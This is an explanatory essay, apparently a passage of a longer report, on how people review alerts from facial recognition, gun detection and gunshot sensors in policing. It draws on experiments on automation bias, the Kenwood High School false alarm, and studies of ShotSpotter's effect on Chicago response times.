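Participants in that study did not know which candidate the software preferred. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested what happens when people do see a verdict. They gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a booklet with 12 pairs of faces to rate from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person). One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", attributed to either a computer or a human. For each pair, half of the volunteers who saw labels got one label and half got the opposite, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the faces.

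The label shifted volunteers' ratings by a full step on the scale. After reading "same person", they needed less resemblance to call two faces a match. The labels did not make them worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, as they would have if volunteers had stopped looking at the faces. Volunteers trusted computers more than people to identify someone, but labels from either source influenced them equally.

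Howard and colleagues analysed this with signal detection theory, a model of how people make uncertain judgements. Suppose each pair gives the viewer an impression of resemblance, x. For pairs of different people, x averages 0. For pairs showing the same person, it averages d′, and in both cases it varies with a standard deviation of 1. The viewer answers "same" when x is above a personal threshold, c. Then

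share of true matches accepted = Φ(d′ − c)

share of false matches accepted = Φ(−c)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With invented values of d′ = 1.5 and c = 0.75, the viewer accepts 77 percent of true matches and 23 percent of false ones. If a "same person" label lowers c to 0.25, the viewer accepts 89 percent of true matches and 40 percent of false ones. The viewer's ability to tell faces apart, d′, has not changed, but nearly twice as many false matches now get through.

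A live facial recognition system alerts the operator only when it labels two faces as the "same person", so every alert pushes the operator towards accepting the match.

Most operators also have less time than those volunteers, who could look for as long as they liked. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 American adults 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and answered again. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system would be right 92.3 percent of the time (72 of the 78 pairs).

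The system's help improved accuracy at every speed, and most when people had the least time. But the participants' average final score was below the system's 92.3 percent, so they would have done better to copy it every time. On the pairs that the system got wrong, seeing its verdict made participants less accurate.

Earlier experiments that Hua and colleagues review had similar results. When the labels came from a real system's scores, most participants failed to catch its errors and also overturned some of its correct decisions. In another experiment, by Fysh and Bindemann, participants followed the on-screen labels even though they had been told to ignore them. This influence seems to grow as the faces become harder to compare. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that an algorithm's decision swayed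 people more when the faces were masked.

Improving on a good system is hard because most opportunities to overrule it are opportunities to make a mistake. In the 2025 experiment, the system was right 72 times and wrong 6 times. If a participant overturns a share r of the correct decisions and a share q of the wrong ones, the number of errors falls only when

6q > 72r, or q > 12r

Someone who mistakenly overturns 5 percent of the correct decisions must catch more than 60 percent of the wrong ones to improve the system.

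The error rates in these experiments probably don't match those of working police operators. Most participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. In the 2025 experiment, the faces disappeared before people saw the verdict, so they could not look again, as an operator with both pictures on the screen can. An earlier version of that experiment, with easier faces, showed the same pattern, but the effect was not statistically significant. But police often work with worse images than these, and White and colleagues found no advantage among officers who used the software every day.

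### When the important case is rare

People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it rarely appears. White and colleagues put the applicant on half of their lists to get reliable results in a short session, but they cite an estimate that only 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. At that rate, an officer who checks 60 lists a day, the average in their study, would see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days. They also cite a laboratory study by Papesh and Goldinger in which people checking photo IDs became worse at detecting mismatches when only 10 percent of the pairs were mismatched. They conclude that performance at work may be substantially poorer than in their experiments.

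Tiredness contributes to this. People become considerably worse at noticing when two faces belong to different people over a single long session, according to research reviewed in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018). But when fraud is rare, even a rested and careful officer has good reason to doubt that an application is fraudulent. Suppose a feature of a photo is 20 times as likely in a fraudulent application as in an honest one. If 1 application in 400 is fraudulent, the probability of fraud when that feature is present is 20 in 419, or slightly under 5 percent, so an officer who lets the photo through will usually be right.

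Reviewers are likely to make different mistakes depending on how often their alerts are false. Of the roughly 2,880 alerts in the Metropolitan Police's 2026 record, officers classed 17 as false, or about 1 in 170. An operator who saw 15 alerts per deployment would see a false one about once every eleven deployments. The operator learns to expect alerts to be right, and so may miss the rare one that is wrong. At a school where hardly anyone brings a gun, a reviewer who has seen months of false alerts for phones and umbrellas may dismiss the one picture that does show a gun.

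Improving the software can also make its remaining errors harder for people to catch. However, *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) found that an algorithm helped people with rare mismatches between two faces, but could also bias them.

### When a review removes more errors than it adds

A reviewer who often makes mistakes can still stop many false alerts. Suppose a reviewer stops 80 percent of false alerts but also 10 percent of correct ones. The effect on 100 alerts depends on how many of them are false.

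| 100 alerts before review | Correct alerts passed on | False alerts passed on | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 correct, 53 false | 42 | 11 | 80% |
| 99 correct, 1 false | 89 | 0.2 | 99.8% |
| 1 correct, 99 false | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |

When about half of the 100 alerts are false, this reviewer stops 42 of the false ones and wrongly rejects only 5 correct ones. That is a strong case for human review, and the reviewer doesn't need to be unusually talented. When 99 of the 100 are correct, the same reviewer stops less than one false alert on average and wrongly rejects 10 correct ones. Review then reduces harm only if a false alert is at least 12 times as bad as a missed event, which it might be if it would lead to an armed stop of the wrong person. The bottom row could describe a school's weapon desk, where the reviewer spares people 79 needless responses but has a 1 in 10 chance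 of dismissing the real gun.

ShotSpotter had practical reasons for adding reviewers. Before 2011, it left dispatchers and police to judge each possible shot. At the 2013 hearing, Greene explained that the company's reviewers dealt with false positives from a system that "doesn't have an ear to listen". People can also use information that the software does not use. An operator may know that the man on the watchlist is already in custody, or notice that the camera has matched a face on a poster.

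There is also a little evidence from street use. In the year to September 2025, the Met's system wrongly flagged ten people in London, and officers did not stop four of them. If officers recognized all four mismatches, their checks prevented 40 percent of the possible wrongful stops. The true share could be lower, because some of the four may have walked away before an officer could reach them.

### Adding a second reviewer

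How much a second reviewer helps depends on how independently they judge alerts. If two reviewers each pass 20 percent of false alerts, only 4 percent get past both when they judge independently, but 20 percent do when the second always follows the first.

Most pairs of reviewers will fall somewhere between these extremes. Let k be the share of cases in which the second reviewer simply follows the first, and suppose that in all other cases they judge independently. The share of false alerts that gets through is then

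0.2 × (k + (1 − k) × 0.2)

If the second reviewer follows the first half of the time, that comes to 12 percent, three times the figure for independent reviewers.

Keeping the first decision secret would prevent this copying, but two people can make the same mistake independently. If 80 of every 100 false alerts are fireworks that any trained listener would recognize, and the other 20 are fireworks that fool everyone, both reviewers will pass the same 20, and the second review will catch no false alerts that the first missed. A second reviewer helps most when they notice different things from the first or have information the first lacked, such as a neighbour's call about fireworks.

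Adding a second reviewer also stops more correct alerts. If both reviewers must approve an alert before it goes out, and each independently stops 10 percent of correct alerts by mistake, only 81 percent of correct alerts get through.

The British port trial has two checks of this kind. A police officer reviews the alert first and refers it to an immigration officer only if the faces appear to match. If the immigration officer agrees, another officer approaches the passenger. The immigration officer therefore knows both that the software found a match and that a police officer accepted it. Howard and colleagues found that human and computer labels were equally influential, so the police officer's approval could sway the immigration officer as well. European Union law is due to require two people to verify some facial recognition matches separately, which would at least address the risk of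 the second reviewer copying the first.

### What database users know about a match

British rules for database searches also call for two checks, first by the operator and then by the investigating officer. How much the second check adds depends partly on what investigators think a match proves. Legally, a match is intelligence, a lead that an investigator has to corroborate before acting on it, and it does not meet the requirement for evidence of identification.

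In 2026 the Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database. According to Biometric Update, nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year, and about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as evidence of identification. The police inspectorate's 2026 report also found this misunderstanding among some investigators, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

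Only 13 percent of eligible users responded, which implies about 6,000 eligible users in total, so the survey cannot establish how common these gaps are. Users interested in facial recognition may have been more likely to reply, and they may know more about it than their colleagues. Or the survey may have attracted users annoyed about their lack of training. The question about training is also limited, because an officer who took a good course 18 months ago would be counted as having no recent training.

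Better training might not make people better at comparing faces. White and colleagues note that nobody had yet validated the existing guidelines for facial comparison training, and that some recommended methods had proved ineffective. It is probably easier to teach investigators that a match is only a lead. An investigator who knows this has a reason to check where the suspect was on the day of the crime, which can expose a mistaken match even if the two faces look identical.

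## Passing an alert to the police, and calling it off

Rejecting an alert protects people only if everyone who might act on the alert learns that it was rejected. The reviewer's doubts can also get lost in the hand-overs, and the officer then cannot know how sure the reviewer was.

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, the reviewers correctly rejected an alert within two minutes, and armed police came anyway.

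### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside the school with three friends after football practice. He had been eating a bag of crisps. The county's school district monitors its cameras with Omnilert software that looks for objects resembling firearms, and the software flagged him.

Most of the clock times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a councilman. The dispatch time comes from a lawsuit that the four students filed in November 2026, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

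| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's system issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school (according to the lawsuit) |
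| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

The district's timeline leaves out an earlier review. An Omnilert spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the company's monitoring team had reviewed the image first and forwarded it because it closely resembled a gun being held. According to the lawsuit, the software had rated the alert at 90 percent confidence. The district's reviewers therefore overruled both the software and the company's staff. This second review worked as intended, 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

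At least six police cars came. According to the lawsuit, officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reported that police detained all four but searched only one. Officers found no gun. PC Gamer's *Multiple police cars showed up to a school* reported that they noticed the crisp packet in a bin about three minutes after detaining the students.

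Body-camera footage shows officers gathering around the picture that had set off the alert, and several concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon (WMAR-2 News, *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*). The students allege that the responding officers already had this picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns (WMAR-2 News, *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*). If so, the officers acted on a few words from the dispatcher when they had better evidence that might have changed their minds.

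Omnilert's spokesperson said that the image would look like a gun to most people even now, and attributed the resemblance to the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it. Allen, who saw the image that night, said it looked like a bag of crisps. Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy.

### How the cancellation got lost

Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school district and ten from the police, The Baltimore Banner reported. According to the lawsuit, the district had set the system to notify administrators and police once Omnilert's staff approved an alert, before the district's own reviewers had judged it. The district says it sends alerts to principals only "for awareness purposes". The cancellation was sent as a separate message, so anyone who missed it still had an alert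 that looked live.

The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators thought someone zooming in on a phone could miss a cancellation arriving by text. She told them she noticed the cancellation only after trying to contact safety staff and hearing from police that the grounds were clear.

The students' lawyer says instead that she overrode the cancellation. The principal's letter to parents, reproduced in WMAR-2 News' *'I don't think a chip bag should be mistaken for a gun'*, mentions the cancellation first and her call to the resource officer second. That order could suggest that she knew of the cancellation when she called, but the letter does not say when she found out. The inspector general's account supports the view that she missed the message, and no court has ruled on the question. A district can address a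 missed message by making cancellations harder to overlook, but a deliberate override would call for a rule about who may overrule the safety office.

The principal's message may also have been more doubtful than the one the patrol officers received. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarized an Ars Technica article, she wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. Six minutes later, officers were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. If the summary is accurate, her doubt was lost somewhere between her, the resource officer, the precinct and the patrol cars.

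Cancelling the alert in Omnilert's system could not stop this. When the principal contacted the resource officer, she started a new report through a separate channel, and nothing in that channel linked it to the cancelled alert. Omnilert says everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation, which would include the ten police recipients. A police sergeant, acting as liaison, had also helped to cancel the alert. The police department therefore knew the alert had been cancelled, but apparently nobody told the officers driving to the school.

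The number of recipients matters because the district's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. If each recipient independently has a 1 percent chance of missing a cancellation, the chance that at least one person misses it is about 14 percent with fifteen recipients (1 − 0.99¹⁵) and about 5 percent with five. Most people who missed a cancellation would not call the police, but over thousands of alerts one of them might.

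The lawsuit describes the inspector general's figure differently, alleging that more than 99 percent of alerts were false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. But an alert can be correct and still need no police response, for example if the camera detects a resource officer's gun. The share of false alerts could therefore be lower than the lawsuit suggests, though it is probably still very high.

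Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," the district's safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner. His team reviews an alert before involving the police, and can often send the principal a picture and ask who the student is. Sending alerts only to the security team removes the route by which the Kenwood alert reached the police, but leaves fewer people to act if that team does not respond. Stoddard said his district had had no false positives, but he also described alerts about toy weapons, which he may count as correct.

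### What changed after Kenwood

The superintendent said the program had done what it was supposed to do by sending an alert for people to check. Omnilert said its involvement ended when the event was marked as resolved in its system, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. The police said officers had "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". These statements are compatible, but they leave unclear who should have made sure that a cancelled alert did not lead to a police response.

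Even the district seemed unsure of its rules. Its spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by contacting the resource officer, but days after the incident said that administrators were expected to work directly with central security staff.

A first review, published eight days after the incident, left the existing procedures unchanged but included a promise to remind people of them. Principals with concerns are to contact one of two senior officials directly, and the police said they would remind resource officers what to do after hours. On 7 November, police searched another school in the district, Parkville High, after an Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database.

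Later that month, the inspector general went further and recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app rather than text messages so that everyone sees the same thing, and train executive staff and police together twice a year. Investigators had been told that administrators received training before the system went live, but could not verify this because the district supplied no attendance logs. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November.

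The report also warned that the district loses control of alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. Training principals makes another unnecessary call less likely, but it doesn't help a dispatcher recognize that a call concerns a cancelled alert. Dispatchers could largely solve this problem by phoning the safety office while officers are on their way. In its response to the lawsuit, Omnilert said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Liability for what happened at Kenwood is now before the court.

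### Hearing "gun" before arriving

Officers use the wording of a dispatch to interpret what they see. Taylor (2020), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, tested this with 306 serving officers in a firearms simulator. He randomly varied what the dispatcher told them, so that differences in their decisions could be attributed to the message rather than to differences between the officers.

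Each of the three groups of officers heard a different version of a call about a possible trespass. Armed with laser guns, the officers then faced a large video screen, according to Forensic Magazine's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force*. In one scenario, the man on the screen pulled out a phone. According to Inlander's *Study*, 62 percent of officers who had been told that he might have a gun shot him, compared with 6 percent of those told that he appeared to be holding a phone.

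In the signal detection model that Howard and colleagues used for faces, the two percentages correspond to shooting thresholds that are 1.9 standard deviations apart, assuming both groups saw the object equally clearly. Officers who had heard about a gun would then have needed to see much less before they fired. The difference may reflect both the word "gun" making officers more willing to shoot and the word "phone" making them less willing.

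Relying on the dispatcher is often sensible, because a report of a gun gives an officer good reason to expect one, and waiting for certainty could be fatal if the report is right. The experiment shows how dangerous this reliance is when the report is wrong. In *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a release from his university, Taylor called the results "clues" about how to prevent future errors.

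A simulator can show that the message changes decisions, but not how often officers would shoot in the street. Nobody can be hurt in a simulator, and officers may expect the exercise to end in shooting. They also cannot move around a figure on a screen as freely as they could around a real person. At Kenwood, officers responding to a report of a weapon drew their guns, but nobody fired. The experiment also used a human dispatcher's message, so it does not show whether officers would be more cautious if told that the report came from software.

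Allen's grandfather believes that race played a part at Kenwood, and has questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The inspector general found no bias in the software. In *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming*, a thesis on police use of force, Forepaugh (2020) used another set of simulations and found that the threat described by the dispatcher affected officers' decisions more than the suspect's race did. Forepaugh described the analysis as preliminary. It concerns officers who have already received a call, so it provides little evidence about whom people choose to report.

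### Number-plate alerts

A number-plate alert can be wrong even when the camera reads the plate correctly. If police recover a stolen car but nobody removes its plate from the list, every camera that reads the plate will send an alert about the car's rightful owner. In 2018, sheriff's deputies in Contra Costa County, California, stopped the privacy campaigner Brian Hofer at gunpoint in a rental car that had been stolen and recovered but was still listed as stolen.

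A misreading causes a false alert when the misread characters match a plate on the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera misreads 1 plate in 50 and that 1 misreading in 1,000 matches a listed plate. A million passing cars would then produce 20,000 misreadings but only 20 false alerts. Adding plates to the list would increase the number of false alerts even if the camera's error rate stayed the same.

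The 2014 appeal court ruling in Green v. City and County of San Francisco describes how one wrong character led to a stop at gunpoint. One night in March 2009, a camera on a police car misread Denise Green's plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750. The photograph was too blurry for the officers to check the reading. They already had someone in custody, so they radioed a description of her car and asked the dispatcher about the plate.

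The dispatcher correctly confirmed that 5SOW750 was listed as stolen, but this did not show that the camera had read Green's plate accurately. A sergeant who heard the radio traffic found her car, assumed that his colleagues had verified the plate, and stopped her without reading all of it himself. Officers pointed guns at Green, handcuffed her and made her kneel. She was driving a Lexus, while the stolen plate belonged to a GMC truck.

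An alert needs two checks. Comparing the photograph with the text, and the car with the vehicle on the list, can expose a misreading in seconds. These comparisons do not reveal an outdated entry, because the plate and the car will both match, so someone also has to ask the agency that listed the car whether it is still missing. An officer who is told only that an alert has been "confirmed" cannot know which checks anyone has made.

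### Alerts that skip the reviewer

In New Orleans, facial recognition alerts went from a private camera network straight to police officers' phones, as The Washington Post revealed in May 2025. Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former police officer, used software to compare passers-by on about 200 cameras with a watchlist. When the software found a possible match, officers received the person's possible identity and the location of the sighting through an app.

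A 2022 New Orleans ordinance let police use facial recognition to look for particular suspects in violent crimes, but they had to send the image to a state centre where trained examiners would check any match. The app bypassed this slower process, so an officer could receive a match that no examiner had seen and decide alone whether it was good enough to justify a stop. At Kenwood the alert also reached the police outside the official route, but only after reviewers had rejected it.

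This arrangement also makes it harder to call off an alert. A reviewer who holds an alert back can correct a mistake before officers know about it. Once the alert is on their phones, somebody has to notice the mistake, find out who has set off in response, and reach them in time. Removing the reviewer saves time on correct alerts, which matters if a wanted person is about to disappear into a crowd. But an officer may then approach the wrong person before anyone has checked the match closely.

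The city's police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the automated alerts to her officers in April 2025, shortly before the Post's report, while the department reviewed whether they complied with the law. The cameras kept running. After ten men escaped from the city's jail that May, Project NOLA's system detected escapees in the French Quarter, and state police caught one of them. In mid-2025, the city council considered a proposal to legalize police use of live facial recognition alerts.

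## What police officers do when an alert arrives

In Chicago, officers who answered a gunshot alert had to search the ground within 25 metres of the reported location for victims, witnesses and evidence. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, a draft study by the economists Topper and Ferrazares (2024), reports that the search took about 20 minutes on average and that police went to about 70 alerts a day once the system was fully installed. During a search, an officer cannot answer another emergency call, even if a firework set off the alert. The alert may also change how the officer sees people nearby, since anyone walking away from the spot could be the person who fired.

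### Delays to other emergency calls

Chicago switched the system on district by district between January 2017 and May 2018 and stopped at 12 of its 22 police districts. Topper and Ferrazares used this staggered start to estimate the system's effect on emergency calls, with a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in response time in districts with sensors) − (change over the same period in districts without them)

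Suppose, with invented numbers, that dispatch slowed from 5 to 7 minutes in districts with sensors and from 5 to 6 minutes elsewhere. The estimated effect of the sensors is 2 minus 1, or 1 minute. This subtraction removes anything that slowed the police across the whole city, such as the pandemic, but not changes that affected only the districts with sensors. Such changes were a concern because Chicago had put sensors in its most violent districts first. The economists therefore examined the year before each district received its sensors and saw little sign that its response times were already diverging from those of other districts.

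The final version, which Topper and Ferrazares (2026) published under the same title in the *Journal of Human Resources*, reports the effects on calls unrelated to gunfire. Once a district had the system, dispatchers took 22 percent longer to send an officer to such a call, officers arrived 13 percent later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9 percent.

In the draft's data on the most urgent common category of call, dispatch took 4.7 minutes on average and arrival 12.9 minutes, so the delays are about 1 minute for dispatch and 1.7 minutes for arrival. About 3 in 100 of these calls led to an arrest. A 9 percent fall therefore means roughly 3 fewer arrests per 1,000 calls, which is small for any one caller but adds up in a city with more than a thousand such calls a day. Officers were also slightly more likely to report finding nobody at the scene, as one would expect if they were arriving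 too late.

The delays were longest when the police were most stretched. Dispatch slowed by 14 percent on days when a district had more officers on duty than usual and by 27 percent on days when it had fewer. Officers arrived about as quickly as before between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m., when there were few gunshot alerts, but nearly three minutes later between 3 p.m. and 11 p.m. This pattern is good evidence that the alerts caused at least part of the delay.

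The alerts may not have caused all of the one-minute delay in dispatch. In districts with sensors, each additional alert in a day was associated with a 6-second increase in the average time to dispatch. A district had about six alerts a day, which would explain around 36 seconds of the delay. The rest could come from alerts that arrived close together, or from something else that changed in those districts at about the same time. For example, Chicago was also opening police technology centres in many of them, though the economists found similar results after accounting for this.

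The alerts took up little police time in total. Topper and Ferrazares estimate that officers spent about 75 hours a day on searches, assuming about three officers went to each alert. That was about half of 1 percent of the roughly 15,000 hours that officers in the 12 districts worked each day. The estimate leaves out travel, and many of the officers on duty were probably not available to answer calls.

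Queues also grow faster than the workload does. In the simplest mathematical model, with a single patrol car and calls arriving at random, the average wait is

wait = average time per call × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the car is busy. If the car is busy 80 percent of the time, a caller waits 4 times as long as an average call takes. At 83 percent the caller waits 4.9 times as long, an increase of 22 percent. The same three-point rise from 40 to 43 percent adds only a tenth as much waiting. A real district has many cars and much shorter waits, but there too, a little extra work causes long delays when nearly every car is already busy.

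The draft includes a rough calculation that Chicago would have needed 36 percent more officers to undo the later arrivals. That seems like far more than it should take to replace half a percent of officers' hours. The estimate is probably so high because adding an officer to an average shift does little to shorten waiting times. A city could do better by adding officers on the evenings when most alerts arrive. It could also give some alerts lower priority than the most urgent emergency calls, whereas Chicago treated every alert as equal to those calls.

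The dispatch figures are more reliable than the arrival figures. Dispatch times were complete, but officers had failed to record an arrival time for about 45 percent of the urgent calls. Chicago's watchdog has pressed the police to close this gap in their records. The results also became less certain when the economists left out the ten districts that never had sensors, which removed about half of their data.

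### Faster arrival at gunfire

Earlier warning of a shooting can speed up the emergency response. The criminologist Eric Piza and his colleagues used more than 15 years of data from Chicago and Kansas City, Missouri, to compare areas that had ShotSpotter with similar areas that did not. The US Justice Department's research agency funded the work. In Kansas City, alerts came an average of 93 seconds before the first emergency call about the same incident, according to *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* (Piza, 2024). This shortened the total time for the police response, the ambulance response and the journey to hospital by almost 12 percent.

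The alerts may also have directed officers to the right place more accurately than emergency calls did. In more than a quarter of cases, the alert and the call gave locations over a block apart. GPS data from patrol cars in both cities showed that officers stopped closer to the reported gunfire when responding to an alert. Stopping near the alert's location doesn't prove that the shooting happened there, but police also recovered more guns in the areas with sensors. In Chicago the increase was greatest at fatal shootings, according to *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* (2024).

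Kansas City police classed a report as "unfounded" when they could not confirm any gunfire, and they were also 15 percent more likely to do this with an alert than with an emergency call. Piza lists false alerts and victims who avoid the police as possible reasons. Another possible reason is that callers can give officers details a sensor cannot, such as which car the shots came from.

After installing the system, neither city solved a larger share of its shootings or had fewer fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings or other violent gun crimes. One likely reason is that a shooter can leave in much less time than the police need to arrive, even when the police have a head start of a minute and a half.

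These results are compatible with the delays in Chicago because they concern different people. Piza measured how soon the police learn about gunfire and how well they respond to it, while Topper and Ferrazares measured how long everyone else waits while officers respond to gunfire. A city can respond faster to shootings but more slowly to other calls, such as burglaries, because the same patrol cars handle both.

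Combining the two studies gives a rough comparison of the time saved and lost. If each of Chicago's 70 daily alerts saved 93 seconds, as in Kansas City, they would save about 1.8 hours a day in total. If calls were evenly spread across the city, the 12 districts would have received about 770 of the most urgent calls a day. A delay of 1.7 minutes to each would add more than 21 hours of waiting a day.

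The comparison cannot show whether the system was worthwhile, because 93 seconds may matter far more to someone bleeding from a gunshot wound than to someone reporting a suspicious person. The draft also cites an estimate that residents report only 12 percent of gunfire. When nobody calls, the police come only because of the alert, and its value depends on how often they find someone who needs help.

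Researchers at the University of Chicago Crime Lab estimated that the system saved about 85 lives a year. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, written by the company's chief executive, describes their method. They compared the share of shooting victims who died on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without sensors. The share was about 4 percentage points lower on the side with sensors, and 4 percent of the 2,124 shootings in those areas in 2023 is 85. The researchers put the chance that the system was saving lives on this scale at only about three in four. Piza's finding that fatal shootings did not fall also makes a saving that large harder to believe, though he studied a different period.

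Any lives saved this way would also have to be weighed against harm to people whose calls the police reached later. Topper and Ferrazares found in their draft that officers arrived 69 seconds later at medical emergencies. Ambulance crews in Chicago may wait for the police before treating a patient if the scene is dangerous.

### Chicago after the sensors were switched off

Chicago ended its ShotSpotter contract in September 2024, which allowed a test of the effect of removing alerts. If alerts had been delaying responses to other calls, those responses should have become faster after the shutdown. *Chicago After Shotspotter*, a website by the UChicago Justice Project, reports that over the next six months, response times to urgent calls that did not concern gunshots fell by an average of 4.2 minutes in police beats that had had sensors.

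In a fierce reply, SoundThinking pointed out that response times also improved by about 2 minutes in beats that had never had sensors, so the shutdown could account for at most 2.2 minutes of the 4.2-minute improvement. Topper and Ferrazares used the same subtraction, and the company is right that 4.2 minutes is a misleading headline figure.

The company also objected that the project compared a summer with a winter. Crime is lower in winter, and the beats with sensors had more crime to begin with, so cold weather might have freed more officers there. The company's month-by-month figures fit this explanation. Compared with other beats, those with sensors were up to 1.8 minutes slower in spring and early summer 2024 and more than 2 minutes faster by December. But the figures cover only one winter, the one after the shutdown. To show that the change was seasonal, the company would need to find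 the same pattern in an earlier winter, when the sensors were still on.

A second comparison on the website largely avoids this problem. Between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, response times fell by 2.36 minutes in beats that used to have sensors and by 1.10 minutes in the others, a difference of 1.26 minutes. SoundThinking wrote that an honest year-on-year comparison would show almost no effect, but did not publish one.

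SoundThinking also objected that the project left out gunshot calls, which the system was meant to help with. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring delays to other emergencies, but the comparison then cannot show what happened to people who were shot. The company's objection to the comparison areas is stronger, because the beats without sensors were mostly in safer parts of the city. Violent crime fell by 11.3 percent in the beats that had lost their sensors, which would have shortened the wait for an officer with or without gunshot alerts.

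SoundThinking cited six studies in which police responded faster to alerts than to calls about gunfire, and Chicago police data showing a difference of about 2.4 minutes. These findings do not contradict the project's claim, because the project measured other calls. But the company's list includes a study of Winston-Salem, North Carolina, that credits the system with a 24 percent fall in aggravated assaults and homicides. That finding conflicts with Piza's results for Chicago and Kansas City.

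The before-and-after comparison is weak evidence on its own, because the project published no statistical tests and other things changed in Chicago during the same year. It is more persuasive alongside the earlier study, because arrivals became about 1.7 minutes slower when Chicago introduced the sensors and about 1.3 minutes faster when it removed them. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* called for a more serious analysis but acknowledged that Chicago may not have had the staff to use the system well. ShotSpotter's critics and supporters may disagree less about staffing than they appear to, since the delays were about half as large on Chicago's better-staffed days.

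### Stops in places with frequent gunshot alerts

Most gunshot alerts do not lead officers to detain anyone. A 2021 review by Chicago's Office of Inspector General linked 1,056 of 50,176 alerts in the city, or 2.1 percent, to at least one recorded stop. Piza found that alerts and emergency calls about gunfire led to similar levels of stops and arrests, and that this was true across racial groups in most instances.

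A similar rate of stops per response can still mean more stops in total. Topper and Ferrazares estimate that ShotSpotter doubled the number of gunfire reports that Chicago police had to answer urgently. If officers stop people at the same rate after alerts as after calls, doubling the responses will about double the stops, all of them in the areas with sensors. According to Piza, the share of residents who were not white was about twice as high in those areas as in the rest of the city, and gun crime was up to one and a half times as high.

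The inspector general also searched officers' written reports and found another 1,366 stops that seemed to involve ShotSpotter but matched none of the alerts in the review. In some of the reports, officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area as part of their reason for stopping a person or patting them down. The inspector general claimed only that some officers did this some of the time. Cities pay for the system so that officers can respond to possible shootings, but these officers were using the history of alerts as a reason to suspect whoever happened to be in the area.

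That history is poor evidence against an individual. A Chicago police district has about 100,000 residents, and districts with sensors averaged six alerts a day. Even if every alert were a real shot fired by a different resident, only 6 people in 100,000 would have fired a gun that day. The number of alerts also depends on where the city put its sensors, because a neighbourhood without them produces no alerts however many shots people fire. The count also includes alerts for which officers found nothing, so frequent fireworks can give a place a reputation for gunfire.

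Piza's comparison covers what officers did when they responded to particular alerts and calls, so it could easily miss stops based on an area's reputation, which may follow neither. Courts have to decide whether such a reputation, or even a single alert, is enough to justify a stop.

### Stops after facial recognition alerts

Live facial recognition gives an officer a particular person to approach. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials of the technology in London and analysed what happened after each of 42 alerts (*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, 2019).

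| What happened after the alert | Number |
|---|---|
| Officers judged that the match was not credible | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was not the one on the watchlist | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was the one on the watchlist | 8 |

The officers rejected 16 of the software's 42 matches and tried to act on the other 26. They managed to stop 22 people, 14 of whom the software had misidentified. Fussey and Murray described a presumption among officers that an alert should lead to an intervention.

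Nobody verified the identities of the 16 people the officers let pass, so it is unclear how much the officers' checks helped. If all 16 were mismatches, the officers caught 16 of 30 false alerts and raised the share of correct matches from 21 percent before their check to 36 percent among the people they stopped. If any of the 16 were correct matches, the officers also let at least one wanted person pass.

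The software has improved much since then. The Met classed only 17 of about 2,880 alerts as false in its 2026 record, compared with at least 14 of 42 in these trials. It is less clear whether officers have become better at spotting the remaining errors. In the year to September 2025, they stopped six of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged, compared with 14 of at most 30 in the trials. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that officers' checks have improved along with the software.

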